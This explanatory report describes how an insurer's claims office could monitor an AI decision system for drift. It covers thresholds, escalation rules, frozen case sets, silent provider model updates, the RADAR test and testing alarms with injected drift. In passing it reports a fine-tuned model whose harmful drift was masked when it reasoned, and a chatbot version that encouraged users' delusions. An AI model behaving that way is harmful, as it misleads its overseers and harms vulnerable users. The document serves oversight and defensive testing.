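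These studies observed working hospitals and didn't vary the alarms at random, so busy periods or sicker patients could explain some of the differences. The claims office also has no equivalent of the lethal heart rhythm, because 60 home-care denials look the same on a chart whether the cause is a fault or chance. Staff would have little basis for judging an alarm except how often that chart's earlier alarms had been real. With four real drifts a year, reducing the false alarms from 73 to 12 would raise the share of alarms that are real from 5% to 25%.

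### Calibrating a threshold on past data

The office can run the charts on past decisions, a method called replay, to check whether its thresholds produce the intended number of false alarms.

1. Choose at least a year of past decisions, and set aside the last few months for a final check.
2. Decide how many false alarms a year staff can investigate.
3. Run every chart day by day, exactly as it would have run at the time. A baseline must not include data from later days.
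4. Count a run of alarms on one chart as a single alarm if staff would have handled them together.
5. Investigate the alarms. Exclude those with a known cause, such as a model update or a new law, and keep those without one.
6. Raise or lower the thresholds until the number of remaining alarms matches the number that staff can handle.
7. Run the charts on the months set aside. If they produce many more alarms than expected, the thresholds fit the earlier data too closely.
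8. Calculate the detection delay at the new thresholds, and compare its cost with that of hiring more staff or monitoring fewer categories.

Suppose the office replays two years of home-care claims with the limit of 59 denials. If the decisions were independent, there would be 1.4 false alarms on average, but the replay produces 9 alarms, and staff find no cause for any of them. Raising the limit to 64 reduces the number to 2, but increases the time needed to detect a rise in the denial rate to 12% from about two days to three.

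Excluding alarms requires care. If staff remove every day with a high value because it looks suspicious, the remaining data will vary too little and the threshold will be too low. Leaving in a real drift will make the threshold too high.

A single year also gives an imprecise estimate. If all the charts together raise 12 false alarms in the replay, the long-run average could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 21 a year. A chart that raises none could still average up to three a year. The office can get more from the same data by picking four-week blocks at random, with repeats allowed, and joining them into many artificial years. Whole blocks preserve most of the correlation between successive days, and using the same blocks for every category preserves the correlation between categories. This can't reproduce events that never happened in the original year, such as an unusually severe winter,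 so the office should repeat the calibration as its records grow.

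## What an escalation rule must say

An escalation rule states in writing which alarm goes to whom, by when, and what happens to the decisions in the meantime. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, lists ways this part of monitoring fails: nobody has set an alert, the alert reaches the wrong team or no team, or nobody has written down how to respond. In one example, a language model's answers grew longer and slowed the service, and the team noticed three weeks later while going through old support tickets. The example combines the experience of several companies, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

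### The parts of a rule

A complete rule for home-care denials might read:

> If the system denies 55 or more home-care claims on at least two of three consecutive days, the monitoring software alerts the head of home-care claims. The head confirms receipt within two hours and reports the likely cause by the end of the next working day. Until the head closes the alert, the system issues no home-care denials. A person decides each claim that the system would have denied, without seeing the system's decision. Only the director of claims may waive this rule, in writing, with a reason, and for at most seven days.

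The rule has nine parts, and leaving out any of them causes a different problem.

| Part | In this rule | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Statistic | Number of denials | On a day with 48 denials among 400 claims, the count looks normal but the rate is 12%, and staff disagree about which matters |
| Category | Home care | Staff watch the total, which takes about 80 days to show the drift |
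| Window | One day | An unchanged system reaches 55 denials every day and a half |
| Threshold | 55 | Each recipient decides what counts as high |
| Persistence | Two of three days | A false alarm comes about every three months |
| Recipient | Head of home-care claims | The alert goes to a shared mailbox that nobody reads |
| Deadline | Two hours, then the next working day | Each week of delay adds 140 extra denials |
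| Interim action | A person decides the denials | The extra denials continue during the investigation |
| Waiver | Director of claims, for seven days | Someone mutes an annoying alarm and forgets to turn it back on |

Requiring two high days out of three allows a threshold as low as 55. If decisions are independent, an unchanged system denies 55 or more home-care claims on about one day in 92, but does so on two days out of three only about once in 12 years. The requirement also lengthens the average delay in detecting a rise to 12% from 1.3 days to 2.7, and during the added time the system denies about 27 more claims than it would have at its old rate. Overdispersion would make false alarms more frequent, especially if high days tend to follow one another.

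The rule is poor at detecting small rises. If the denial rate goes from 8% to 9%, the first alarm takes nearly four months on average, compared with about 13 days for the CUSUM. The office therefore needs a second rule that uses a longer window.

### Pairing a long window with a short one

Engineers who run online services have a similar problem, because a service can fail suddenly or lose a few requests every hour for weeks. Google's *Site Reliability Workbook* recommends alerts that each use two time windows. The method starts from a target, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, and the burn rate is how fast the service uses that budget. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly 30 days.

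The threshold depends on how much of the budget the service may use before someone gets an alert. The formula in Splunk's *Burn rate alerts* is

burn rate threshold = hours in the whole period × share of budget used / hours in the long window.

Using 2% of a 30-day error budget in one hour is a burn rate of 720 × 0.02 / 1 = 14.4. The alert sounds only if the burn rate is above 14.4 over both the last hour and the last five minutes. Splunk follows Google in setting each short window at a twelfth of the long one. The second pair of windows, one of six hours and one of 30 minutes, allows 5% of the budget, which gives a threshold of 6. In its summary of the workbook, *Error budget is all you need part 1* (yair_stark, 2022) adds a third long window of 72 hours with 10% of the budget, for a threshold of 1.

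The long window provides enough evidence to avoid most false alarms, and the short one lets the alarm stop soon after a repair. Google's *How to alert on SLOs* uses the term "reset time" for how long an alarm takes to stop. It also says that no alert can have perfect precision (no false alarms), perfect recall (no missed problems), instant detection and instant reset all at once.

Google's windows would not suit the claims office. If the office tolerates 150 extra home-care denials in 30 days, or five a day, a burn rate of 14.4 means three extra denials an hour. The system decides about 21 home-care claims an hour and usually denies 1.7 of them, so the hourly alarm would go off at five denials. Even without drift, the system would deny five or more claims in an hour about once every two days. The five-minute window would usually contain only one or two claims. The office should choose its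 windows by the number of decisions they contain.

A more suitable pair of windows would be 14 days and two days, with an alarm if the system denies at least 9% of home-care claims in both, which is 630 denials in 14 days and 90 in two. Suppose a fault raises denials to 60 a day for a week before engineers repair it. With the long window alone, the alarm would continue for about ten days after the repair, because the total would still include days from that week. The two-day total falls back to about 80 by the second day after the repair, so the paired alarm usually stops then. A new alarm a week later therefore points to a new problem.

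### What to check after an alarm

The person who receives the alarm should start with the cheapest checks, because they can explain many alarms within an hour.

1. Check the data feed. If a program loads one day's log twice, the count rises to 80 denials among 1,000 claims, although the system has not changed. Missing records, late batches and new outcome codes can have similar effects.
2. Split the rise in home-care denials into case mix and rates. More claims for round-the-clock care could explain all of it.
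3. Run the system again on a frozen case set, to find out whether it now decides the same files differently.
4. Have people decide a random sample from the affected category without seeing the system's decisions, to find out how often the system is wrong.

#### Deciding the frozen cases again

A frozen case set is a fixed set of past cases that the office runs through the system at intervals. Suppose the office draws 1,000 home-care files at random from the baseline and stores each one exactly as the system received it, with the system's decision. The share of frozen cases whose outcome changed is the number with a different outcome in the new run, divided by 1,000. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) calls a similar measure the mismatch.

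In this example, 30 outcomes (3%) change. The system now denies 28 claims that it used to approve and approves two that it used to deny. Denials therefore rise from 80 to 106, and the denial rate rises from 8.0% to 10.6%.

The 3% alone is weak evidence, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. When Chen and colleagues ran two versions of GPT-3.5 twice each on an opinion survey, 2.8% of answers differed between runs for the March 2023 version and 7.0% for the June version. An unchanged system might therefore change 30 outcomes in 1,000.

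The direction of the changes is much stronger evidence. In two runs of an unchanged system, a difference is as likely to go one way as the other, so the probability that at least 28 of 30 differences would go from approval to denial is less than one in two million. If the office treated the runs as separate samples rather than paired ones, 106 denials would be only about two standard deviations above 80.

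This argument works only if the office chose the files without regard to their outcomes. If it had chosen only approved claims, every random change would be away from approval.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends comparing a model with itself to measure the random variation between runs, and stating the smallest change the test can detect. If 3% of outcomes change at random between runs, a test of 1,000 cases will detect a rise of about two percentage points nine times out of ten, with a 5% probability of a false alarm. Most of the noise in Kaplan's experiments came from the models themselves, not from the AI grader, so adding questions improved precision more than a better grader would have.

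His experiments also show why the settings matter. He fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and gradually increased the share that was harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning switched off, it got steadily worse as the share grew. An insurer that tests its frozen cases with reasoning on, but switches it off for live claims to save money, could miss similar drift.

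#### Auditing without showing the system's decision

The office needs a blind audit to find out which version of the system was right, because the frozen cases do not show this. In the audit, reviewers decide each claim themselves instead of judging whether the system's denial is defensible.

Suppose blind reviewers disagree with 5% of the usual denials and 50% of the borderline ones. After the drift, the system issues 40 usual denials and 20 borderline ones a day, so the reviewers disagree with (40 × 5% + 20 × 50%) / 60 = 20% of all denials. Reviewers who could see the system's decisions would probably still disagree with only about 5%.

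Distinguishing an error rate of 5% from one of 10% takes about 220 files, or 240 with the correction for whole numbers, as in the monthly check of category labels. The office would conclude that the error rate is above 5% if the reviewers found at least 19 errors in the 240.

If the office wants to measure the error rate among denials, all 240 files should be denials, because a random sample of 240 home-care claims would contain only about 29. But reviewers who receive only denials will soon guess what the system decided, so the office should mix in a similar number of approvals. It should also include some denials from before the drift for comparison.

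### When a provider changes the model under the same name

The frozen case set is especially useful if the office rents a language model from a provider, because the provider may change the model, its instructions or the computers that run it while the model name in the office's log stays the same.

Chen and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2023 by comparing the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On questions from a US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Some of the changes must have been corrections or moves from one wrong answer to another, so much of the difference between versions was not visible in the accuracy figure.

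In Chen and colleagues' best-known result, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, cite this as a change without a new version, but Chen and colleagues compared two dated versions. The newer version had also started putting formatting marks around its code. After the researchers removed text that was not code, its success rate was 70%, compared with 52% for the older version. A company that automatically ran the code unedited would still have had a serious problem.

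Better evidence of changes under a fixed name comes from 2025. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how OpenAI's models respond to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. In August 2025, the model behind the name gpt-5-chat-latest showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as encouraging a delusion, as helpful behaviour. In October the ratio was roughly reversed. An older model tested at the same times hardly changed, so a difference in the testing is a less likely explanation. However, the comparison covers only 14 conversations, another AI model graded them, and the word "latest" suggests that OpenAI intended to update the model.

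For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent a single letter every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, the addresses through which software reaches a model. They recorded the probabilities that each model gave to possible first words (or parts of words) of its reply, and tested whether the averages had shifted. They found 36 likely changes across the 147 endpoints of six of the ten providers, or a little over one per endpoint per year. The test can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and many of the changes may have been too small to alter a decision.

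Providers can also make changes by accident. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 when users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with altered instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a faulty update. According to Chishti and colleagues, Anthropic reported in 2025 that a routing error affected up to 16% of requests to one of its models.

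A provider's own tests are unlikely to include home-care claims, so the claims office can't rely on them. Chishti and colleagues propose that companies write down the behaviour they require, test it separately for each kind of risk, and block an update that fails. They tried this with 25 prompts and checked many of the answers by hand. In one case, a model's database code passed a test one day and failed it the next. The researchers suggest that a silent update was the cause, but random variation could explain a single failure. A company also can't block a silent update, because it isn't given a choice of versions.

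### Whether every change should raise an alarm

Chauvin and colleagues want to detect any systematic change in a model's answers, since any change could affect the software that depends on it. The test in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) is similarly broad. The test starts from the assumption that the model's internal numbers are unchanged, and any evidence against that counts as a detection. In *Deciding When to Decide*, Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026) object that conditions change constantly and that most changes don't justify replacing a decision rule. They would raise an alarm only when the current rule has become clearly worse than the best available one.

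#### A test for whether the current rule is still good enough

The test by Zheng and colleagues is called RADAR. It estimates the optimality gap, which is the average cost of the current rule minus the lowest average cost that any permitted rule could achieve under today's conditions. It raises an alarm if the gap exceeds a tolerance, τ. The test has three steps:

1. Infer what the organisation cares about from the rule it originally chose, assuming that this rule was the best one at the time.
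2. Use half of the recent data to find the rule that would be best now.
3. Use the other half to compare the costs of the two rules.

Splitting the data matters because the new rule would look better than it is on the data used to find it. Let d be the average cost difference in the second half, s the standard deviation of the differences and m the number of cases. The alarm sounds when √m × (d − τ) / s exceeds 1.645, which gives a false-alarm probability of 5%.

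Suppose the claims office uses a model to estimate the probability that the criteria exclude a claim, and denies claims above 80%. If a wrong denial is W times as bad as a wrong approval, the best cut-off is W / (W + 1), so a cut-off of 80% implies that W is 4. If more claims now have high probabilities, the denial rate may rise from 8% to 12%, but 80% is still the best cut-off as long as the probabilities are accurate. A count of denials would raise an alarm in this case, and RADAR should not. If the probabilities became inaccurate, the denial rate might stay at 8% even though a different cut-off would now be better, and only RADAR could detect that.

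However, RADAR needs information that a count does not. The office has to know the form of the cost function, the possible alternative rules and how large a gap it will tolerate. To calculate the costs, it also has to know which decisions were wrong, and it seldom does. If the original rule was a mistake, the first step will treat it as a preference, so an office that had carelessly set its cut-off at 50% would appear to consider wrong denials and wrong approvals equally bad.

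In one experiment, Zheng and colleagues used pictures of clothing to represent demand for shop products. When the pictures shifted the most but demand for each product group stayed the same, a general test for change raised an alarm in all 50 trials and RADAR in 6% of them. When demand changed enough to matter, RADAR detected the change in 68% of trials and the general test in 66%. RADAR's advantage in this experiment was therefore mainly fewer false alarms.

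The researchers also applied RADAR to the zones that police in Atlanta used from December 2011 to March 2019. A general test for change exceeded its threshold at every check. RADAR, with a tolerance of 20%, first raised an alarm in June 2016. The zones that replaced the old ones in 2019 reduced the workload imbalance by 43%, so a better plan existed by then, but this does not show that June 2016 was the right time for an alarm. A different tolerance could also have changed the date.

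RADAR also assumes that the decision rule stays fixed while the world changes, but in the home-care drift the rule changed. Since the extra denials are all defensible, a cost function that counts only errors would show no loss. For the test to detect the drift, the office would have to add a penalty for treating similar claimants differently.

The office can use both sides' methods for different purposes. A small change in the model's probabilities can trigger an automatic run of the frozen cases, which takes few resources. A person should get an alarm only if those results or the live counts change by more than the minimum size. If the office has enough known outcomes, a test like RADAR could then help it decide whether to replace the rule.

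### What to do with the decisions in the meantime

A full diagnosis can take several days. Suppose the office has enough spare staff to decide 100 more home-care files a day, and the system has started denying 60 claims a day instead of 40.

| Interim action | Extra files for staff a day | Growth of the backlog a day | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 0 | 20 more people a day are denied care |
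| Send only the denials to people | 60 | 0 | Errors among the approvals continue |
| Send all home-care claims to people | 450 | 350 | Everyone waits, including people with clear cases |
| Return to the previous model | 0 | 0 | The old model may have other faults or may no longer be available |
| Stop deciding home-care claims | 0 | 500 | Nobody gets a decision |

The system already refers 50 home-care claims a day to people, so sending them all 500 would add 450 a day. After five days of this, 1,750 claims would be waiting. A repaired system could clear them quickly, but the claimants would already have gone without an answer.

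The office also has to consider which mistakes it can undo. It may be able to recover money it paid by mistake, or at least calculate the loss. Reversing a denial on appeal doesn't give someone back the weeks of care they missed. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) make a similar distinction in *RADE* between failures with a reasonable price, such as a mistaken refund, and severe harms, which they would limit separately instead of trading them against savings. They also argue, without measuring it, that human review can make a system too slow to use.

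When denials rise without explanation, the best first step is probably to send only the denials to human reviewers. This stops the extra denials without creating a backlog, and 40 of the 60 people affected would have been denied anyway. The reviewers have to work blind here too. If the system had instead begun to approve claims that the criteria exclude, the office would need to hold a share of the approvals.

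Returning to the previous model is better once the frozen cases show that an update caused the change, but it would be a mistake if the update implemented a new law. An office that rents its model may have no previous version to return to, so it should arrange an alternative in advance. Stopping the system makes sense if its data feed is corrupt or it is making clear and serious errors.

### Monitoring duties under the EU AI Act

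The EU AI Act will require some organisations to monitor systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 72 requires providers, the organisations that develop a system or put their name on it, to have a documented plan for collecting and analysing data on its performance throughout its life. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to monitor it according to the provider's instructions and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

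Neither article prescribes a statistic, a threshold or a frozen case set. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who receives essential benefits and services, and systems that assess risk or set prices for health insurance. A private insurer's claims system might fall outside both descriptions.

These duties do not apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

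## Testing that the rules fire

If nothing goes wrong, the home-care rule raises an alarm about once in 12 years. The office could run it for a decade without finding out that someone had mistyped the threshold, renamed a column in the log or left an old address in the alert. Google's *Monitoring*, a chapter of the company's handbook for engineers, warns that an alerting rule will very likely not fire for months or years after someone sets it up. The office therefore has to create the conditions for an alarm on purpose to find out whether its rule works.

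### Four tests

There are four ways to do this, and each covers a different part of the path from a decision to a person's response.

| Test | What the office does | What a pass proves | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test | Gives the rule hand-made counts | The code applies the rule as written | Whether the rule is any good |
| Replay | Runs the monitor on past days with injected drift | The rule detects drift of that size and shape in data like the past | Whether live records reach the monitor |
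| Marked test cases | Sends invented claims through the live system | The system logs and counts claims correctly, and the alarm sounds | Whether anyone responds |
| Drill | Triggers an alarm and follows it to the recipient | That person received the alarm and could act on it | Whether the same would happen on another day |

A unit test takes only a few numbers. The home-care rule requires 55 or more denials on at least two of three consecutive days, so the office might try these counts:

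| Denials on successive days | Should the alarm sound? | Mistake the test would catch |
|---|---|---|
| 55, 40, 55 | Yes, on day 3 | "More than 55" instead of "55 or more" |
| 54, 54, 54 | No | A threshold that is too low |
| 90, 40, 40 | No | No persistence condition |
| 55, 40, 40, 55 | No | A window of four days |
| 55, no data, no data, 55 | No | Skipping days without data and treating the rest as consecutive |

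Engineers at Google write artificial series of measurements and check which alerts these set off. The chapter recommends testing separately that the software reports different numbers when conditions change, that the rule turns those numbers into the expected alert, and that the alert goes to the right destination. It calls this kind of testing largely underdeveloped.

### Live tests that don't affect claimants

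The office must not test its alarm by denying real claims that it would otherwise approve. In a replay, it changes outcomes only in a copy of the log. In a live test, it uses invented claims and several safeguards:

- Each test claim belongs to an invented claimant, with an identifier from a reserved range. Copying a real file could expose someone's medical details.
- The mark that identifies a test claim is stored outside the file that the system reads, because a language model might treat marked files differently.
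- The software that sends letters, makes payments and notifies care agencies rejects every marked claim. Engineers confirm this with one claim before they send a batch.
- Official counts, baselines, training data and reports to regulators leave out marked claims.
- All the test claims are ones that the system should clearly deny, so they don't take up the time of the staff who handle referrals.
- One named person can stop the test at any moment.

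If the decision-maker is an agent that can make payments or send messages, it also needs harmless copies of those tools during the test.

The monitor then applies the rule twice, once to real claims alone and once to real and marked claims together. It labels any alarm from the second calculation "test". If the office adds 35 marked denials a day to the usual 40, the combined count averages 75, and the test alarm should sound on the second day almost every time. The invented claims should differ from each other, because a duplicate filter might otherwise remove them before the system decides them.

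A drill tests the steps that follow those tested by the marked cases. A controller triggers the home-care alarm without telling the head of home-care claims when it will happen, then records when the head confirms receipt, whether a deputy takes over if the head is away, and whether the head knows how to send denials to human reviewers. During the drill, the head sends the reviewers only marked claims. A drill on the evening before a public holiday will probably reveal more than a drill on a Tuesday morning.

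Drills are impractical to repeat hundreds of times, so they are more useful for finding faults than for measuring reliability. A response that fails 63% of the time still has about a 1 in 20 chance of passing three drills in a row.

### Replaying past days with injected drift

Replay takes little enough effort that the office can measure how often a rule works. If the rule only counts denials, any past approvals can be changed to denials for the test. If the monitor also uses scores or reason codes, or if auditors will read the files, borderline approvals make the test fairer because a plainly wrong denial would be too easy to spot. The office can identify borderline approvals from the system's own scores or have reviewers mark them. Suppose about 40 of the 410 home-care approvals a day are borderline.

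The procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose a past period without any known drift.
2. Join random four-week blocks from that period into a run of 20 weeks.
3. Pick a random day for the drift to start, so that it begins on different weekdays and at different levels of the CUSUM.
4. From that day on, turn a set share of the borderline approvals into denials.
5. Run the live monitor on the altered days in order, without changing its thresholds.
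6. Record whether an alarm sounds and how many days after the start. Count an alarm before the start as a false alarm.
7. Repeat for other sizes and shapes of drift, and for a size of zero.

*Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) uses a similar sequence to compare five ways of monitoring a model at several hospitals. The researchers resampled recorded data, inserted drift of a chosen strength and duration at random points, ran the monitors and compared the alarms with the known location of the drift. They too had to assume that the recorded data contained no drift already. If it did, the old drift could set off an alarm that the test would wrongly count as detecting the inserted drift.

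In pseudocode, the claims office's replay looks like this:

```
function replay(shape, size, runs, limit):
    repeat runs times:
        days  = random 4-week blocks of past days, joined to 20 weeks
        start = random day in weeks 9 to 12

        for each day from start onwards:
            share = dose(shape, size, day - start)
            for each borderline home-care approval that day:
                with probability share, change it to a denial

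        monitor = fresh copy of the live monitor
        alarm   = first day on which monitor(days) raises an alarm

        if alarm is before start:             record "false alarm"
        else if alarm - start + 1 <= limit:   record "detected" and the delay
        else:                                 record "missed"
```

The function `dose` sets how the size of the change varies over time. For a sudden step it always returns the full size, for a ramp it returns a share of the full size that grows every day, and for a burst it returns zero after the burst ends. Changes to categories or to the feed each need a few lines of separate code.

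The table shows what this simulation would give for a sudden step if decisions were independent. The values for the two-of-three rule are calculated from the binomial distribution, and the simulation would approach them after very many runs. With 1,000 runs, a simulated detection rate would usually be within three percentage points of the calculated one. The last column repeats the average delays of the CUSUM tuned to a rise to 9%.

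| Borderline approvals denied | Denial rate | Detected within 14 days | Detected within 30 days | Average delay, two-of-three rule | Average delay, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (null run) | 8% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 4,300 days | 530 days |
| 1 in 16 | 8.5% | 2% | 5% | 560 days | 40 days |
| 1 in 8 | 9% | 11% | 23% | 114 days | 13 days |
| 1 in 4 | 10% | 67% | 92% | 13 days | 5 days |
| 1 in 2 | 12% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 2.7 days | 2.4 days |

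An office that tested only the drift size in the last row would conclude that the two rules are about equally good. At half that size, the two-of-three rule fails to catch a third of drifts within two weeks, and at a quarter, it fails to catch nearly nine in ten. Real past days are likely to vary more than they would if decisions were independent, so replaying them should give somewhat different figures and more false alarms.

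The replay also has to reproduce the delay before information reaches the monitor. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested monitors on simulated drift in a mental-health model. The model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were right, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. One monitor never raised an alarm, and another raised scattered alarms unrelated to the size of the drift. A third tracked precision itself, which it could only calculate once the right answers arrived. When the answers took a week, its alarms came several steps late, and when they took a month, it raised none during the simulation, which covered about 34 days. A simulation with immediate answers would have made that monitor look far better than it could be in practice.

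### Six shapes of drift

A rule that detects a sudden step can still miss other changes. The office should therefore test its rules against at least the following six changes, each of which it can simulate by editing a copy of the log.

| Shape | Injected change | Two-of-three rule for home care | What should raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden step | Denial rate goes from 8% to 12% and stays there | Alarm after 2.7 days on average | This rule |
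| Slow ramp | Denial rate rises by 0.1 points a day | Alarm after about 23 days, when the rate is about 10.3% | CUSUM |
| Short burst | The system denies every home-care claim for one day | Alarm in about 4% of runs | Daily limit of 59 denials |
| Offsetting changes | 20 more home-care denials and 20 fewer visit denials a day | Alarm after 2.7 days | This rule, while a chart of the total stays silent |
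| Relabelled categories | The 20 extra denials move to "other" | No alarm except by chance | Chart of the "other" category |
| Silent feed | Home-care records stop arriving | No alarm | Check on the number of records |

The burst reveals a serious gap in the rule. If a fault made the system deny all 500 home-care claims on one day and then disappeared, the count would be high on only one of three days. The rule would raise an alarm only if an ordinary day close to the burst also happened to have 55 denials. The persistence condition causes this gap, but it also prevents many false alarms. The office can close the gap by running the daily limit alongside the persistence condition.

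The ramp does much less damage than the step in its first few days, but the rule takes far longer to detect it. By the time the rule fires, the ramp has caused about 140 extra denials, compared with about 54 for the step.

#### When the feed goes silent

A rule that fires only when denials are high can't detect missing data, because missing data shows up as zero denials. If the program that copies home-care decisions to the monitor stops working, the chart will look unusually good.

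Partial losses are harder to notice. Suppose a quarter of the home-care records go missing in the same week that the denial rate rises to 12%. The monitor receives 375 claims a day and counts 45 denials, well below 55. The number of claims is a better clue, because 375 is more than five standard deviations below the usual 500.

The office therefore needs a rule that fires when records stop arriving. If claims arrived evenly day and night, the system would decide about 21 home-care claims an hour, and an hour without any would happen by chance about once in a billion hours. Real claims arrive less evenly, so the office would base the maximum allowed gap on the longest gaps during past nights and weekends.

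The monitor can also stop running. A common safeguard is to have it send a short message every morning, even when nothing is wrong, to a separate program that alerts someone if the message doesn't arrive. The second program should run on other equipment so that one failure doesn't stop both. To test this, the office switches off the feed on a copy of the system and then switches off the monitor.

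### How many runs a claim needs

If the true probability of a miss is m, the probability that all of n independent runs raise an alarm is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the m for which this probability is 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 runs, this gives 1 − 0.05^0.02 = 5.8%, so an office whose alarm sounded in all 50 runs could still miss one drift in 17. For larger n, m is close to 3/n, so bounding the miss rate near 1% takes about 300 runs.

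| Runs | Highest plausible miss rate if none missed | If one missed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

The bound holds for one size and one shape of drift. If 300 runs with a step to 12% all succeed, that doesn't show whether the rules would catch a rise to 9%. The runs also have to differ from each other, because 300 replays of the same four weeks with different random denials mostly test how the rules perform on those four weeks.

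*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* shows how uncertain the results of a small test can be, even on a very large dataset. Engineers at the Turkish online retailer Trendyol injected drift into a table of 137.5 million rows, divided into 50 segments, and ran each combination of drift shape and size once. In the test of a large sudden drift, the best detector raised an alarm in 20 of the 21 segments with drift. The engineers put the 95% interval for that detection rate at 77% to 99%, which is approximate because neighbouring segments were not independent.

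### Why null runs have to be long

A monitor that always raises an alarm will pass any test that checks only whether it detects drift. In the Trendyol experiment, three of the five detectors raised alarms in at least 98% of the segments, whether or not the engineers had injected drift there. One of these detectors did so because columns of identification numbers had different values in the segments than in the baseline sample, for reasons unrelated to drift. If the engineers had looked only at the segments with drift, all three would have scored 100%.

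With the larger drift, which changed between 5% and 10% of the artificial yes-or-no labels, the better of the other two detectors caught 80% of the affected segments and gave false alarms in 3% of the segments without drift. With the smaller drift, which changed less than 0.6% of the labels, this detector found nothing. For comparison, the 20 extra home-care denials change 0.2% of the claims office's decisions.

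One segment with no injected drift still set off the detectors. The engineers attribute the spike to ordinary daytime traffic. Surprises like this in real records are a reason to run null tests on past data as well as artificial streams.

A null run has to be long because good rules rarely give false alarms. As with misses, if a rule gives no false alarm in T simulated days, the true rate could still be as high as 3/T a day. Singh tested each setting five times for 30 days, a total of 150 days. A detector that raised no alarm in that time could still average one every 50 days, or about seven a year. To show that a rule gives at most one false alarm a year, the office needs three simulated years without any, and to confirm the figure of one in 12 years, it needs 36.

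Estimating a false-alarm rate to within about 20% requires roughly 100 false alarms. The CUSUM produces one every 530 days, so the test needs 53,000 simulated days. A computer can simulate them quickly, but they all come from the same one or two years of records, so the result is not evidence about unusual winters or new kinds of claim.

The office should also run the null test on data that it did not use to set the thresholds. In the SHIFT-JEV experiment, some false-alarm rates exceeded the 5% target even after calibration. *What Changed?* (2026) used separate random streams to calibrate detectors and to evaluate them. Two detectors that track a model's errors, DDM and EDDM, gave false alarms on stable data at every setting the researchers tried. Another, the Page–Hinkley test, stopped giving false alarms only at a threshold at which it missed every drift in one group of streams, so no setting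 tried for these three detectors passed both parts of the test.

#### Setting the pass criteria first

The office should write down what counts as a pass before it sees any results. Otherwise it can turn a failure into a pass by changing the time limit. Suppose managers want the two-of-three rule to detect 90% of rises to a 10% denial rate. The rule detects 67% of them within 14 days and 92% within 30 days, so it fails with a 14-day limit and passes with a 30-day limit. Either limit could be reasonable, but the choice should depend on how many extra denials the office can accept.

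For the home-care rules, the criteria might be:

- After a step to 12%, the two-of-three rule raises an alarm within 14 days in 300 of 300 runs.
- After a step to 9%, the CUSUM raises an alarm within 30 days in at least 270 of 300 runs.
- In 100 simulated years without drift, the two rules together raise at most 100 false alarms.
- After the feed stops, an alarm reaches a person within two hours in every test.

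If the monitor fails and the office changes a threshold, it has to repeat all the runs, including the null ones, with fresh random days.

### Errors that made no difference to the monitors

In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) used injected errors to test a system with deeper faults, an early-stage agent that checks a company's invoices, purchase orders, shipping records and bank statements for unrecorded debts. They generated 120 bundles of ten audit documents each for fictional manufacturers. Twenty bundles were clean, and each of the other 100 contained one error of a known type, such as a wrong total, a supplier whose details differed between documents, or dates in an impossible order. There were five types of error and four levels of difficulty.

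The 100 companies with an error also had a clean version of their documents, so the researchers could run the agent on both and compare the results. With the 20 clean bundles, this made 220 runs. The monitors analysed records of the agent's work rather than the documents themselves. These records included how many fields the agent had extracted, how confident it was and how long each stage took.

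The monitors produced 10,453 findings, and the pattern was the same with and without an injected error. One monitor, which checked whether extracted values had a basis in the documents, averaged 45.7 findings a run and varied by only about one from run to run. It therefore fired on every run, whether or not the run contained an error. Without the clean runs, someone could have mistaken this for perfect detection.

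Boston and colleagues attribute the result to two faults in the agent that they knew about from the start. The field extractor treated every document as an invoice, so it failed in the same way on every purchase order and bank statement, whatever the amounts. The component meant to compare each document with others received no others to compare, and it passed everything. Wrong totals therefore could not affect the agent's behaviour, so the monitors could not detect them.

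This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't fully establish it, because the researchers did not repair the faults and run the agent again. Even in a working agent, records of timing and completeness might look the same when a total is wrong. The researchers predict that monitors will detect such errors after the repairs.

The monitors did find evidence of the faults themselves. The constant 45.7 findings pointed to the misuse of the invoice format. Two monitors that compared runs raised findings in 41% of runs, which the researchers attribute to variable effects of the same faults. The system sorted all findings by severity and would have sent 243 of them, about 2%, to people.

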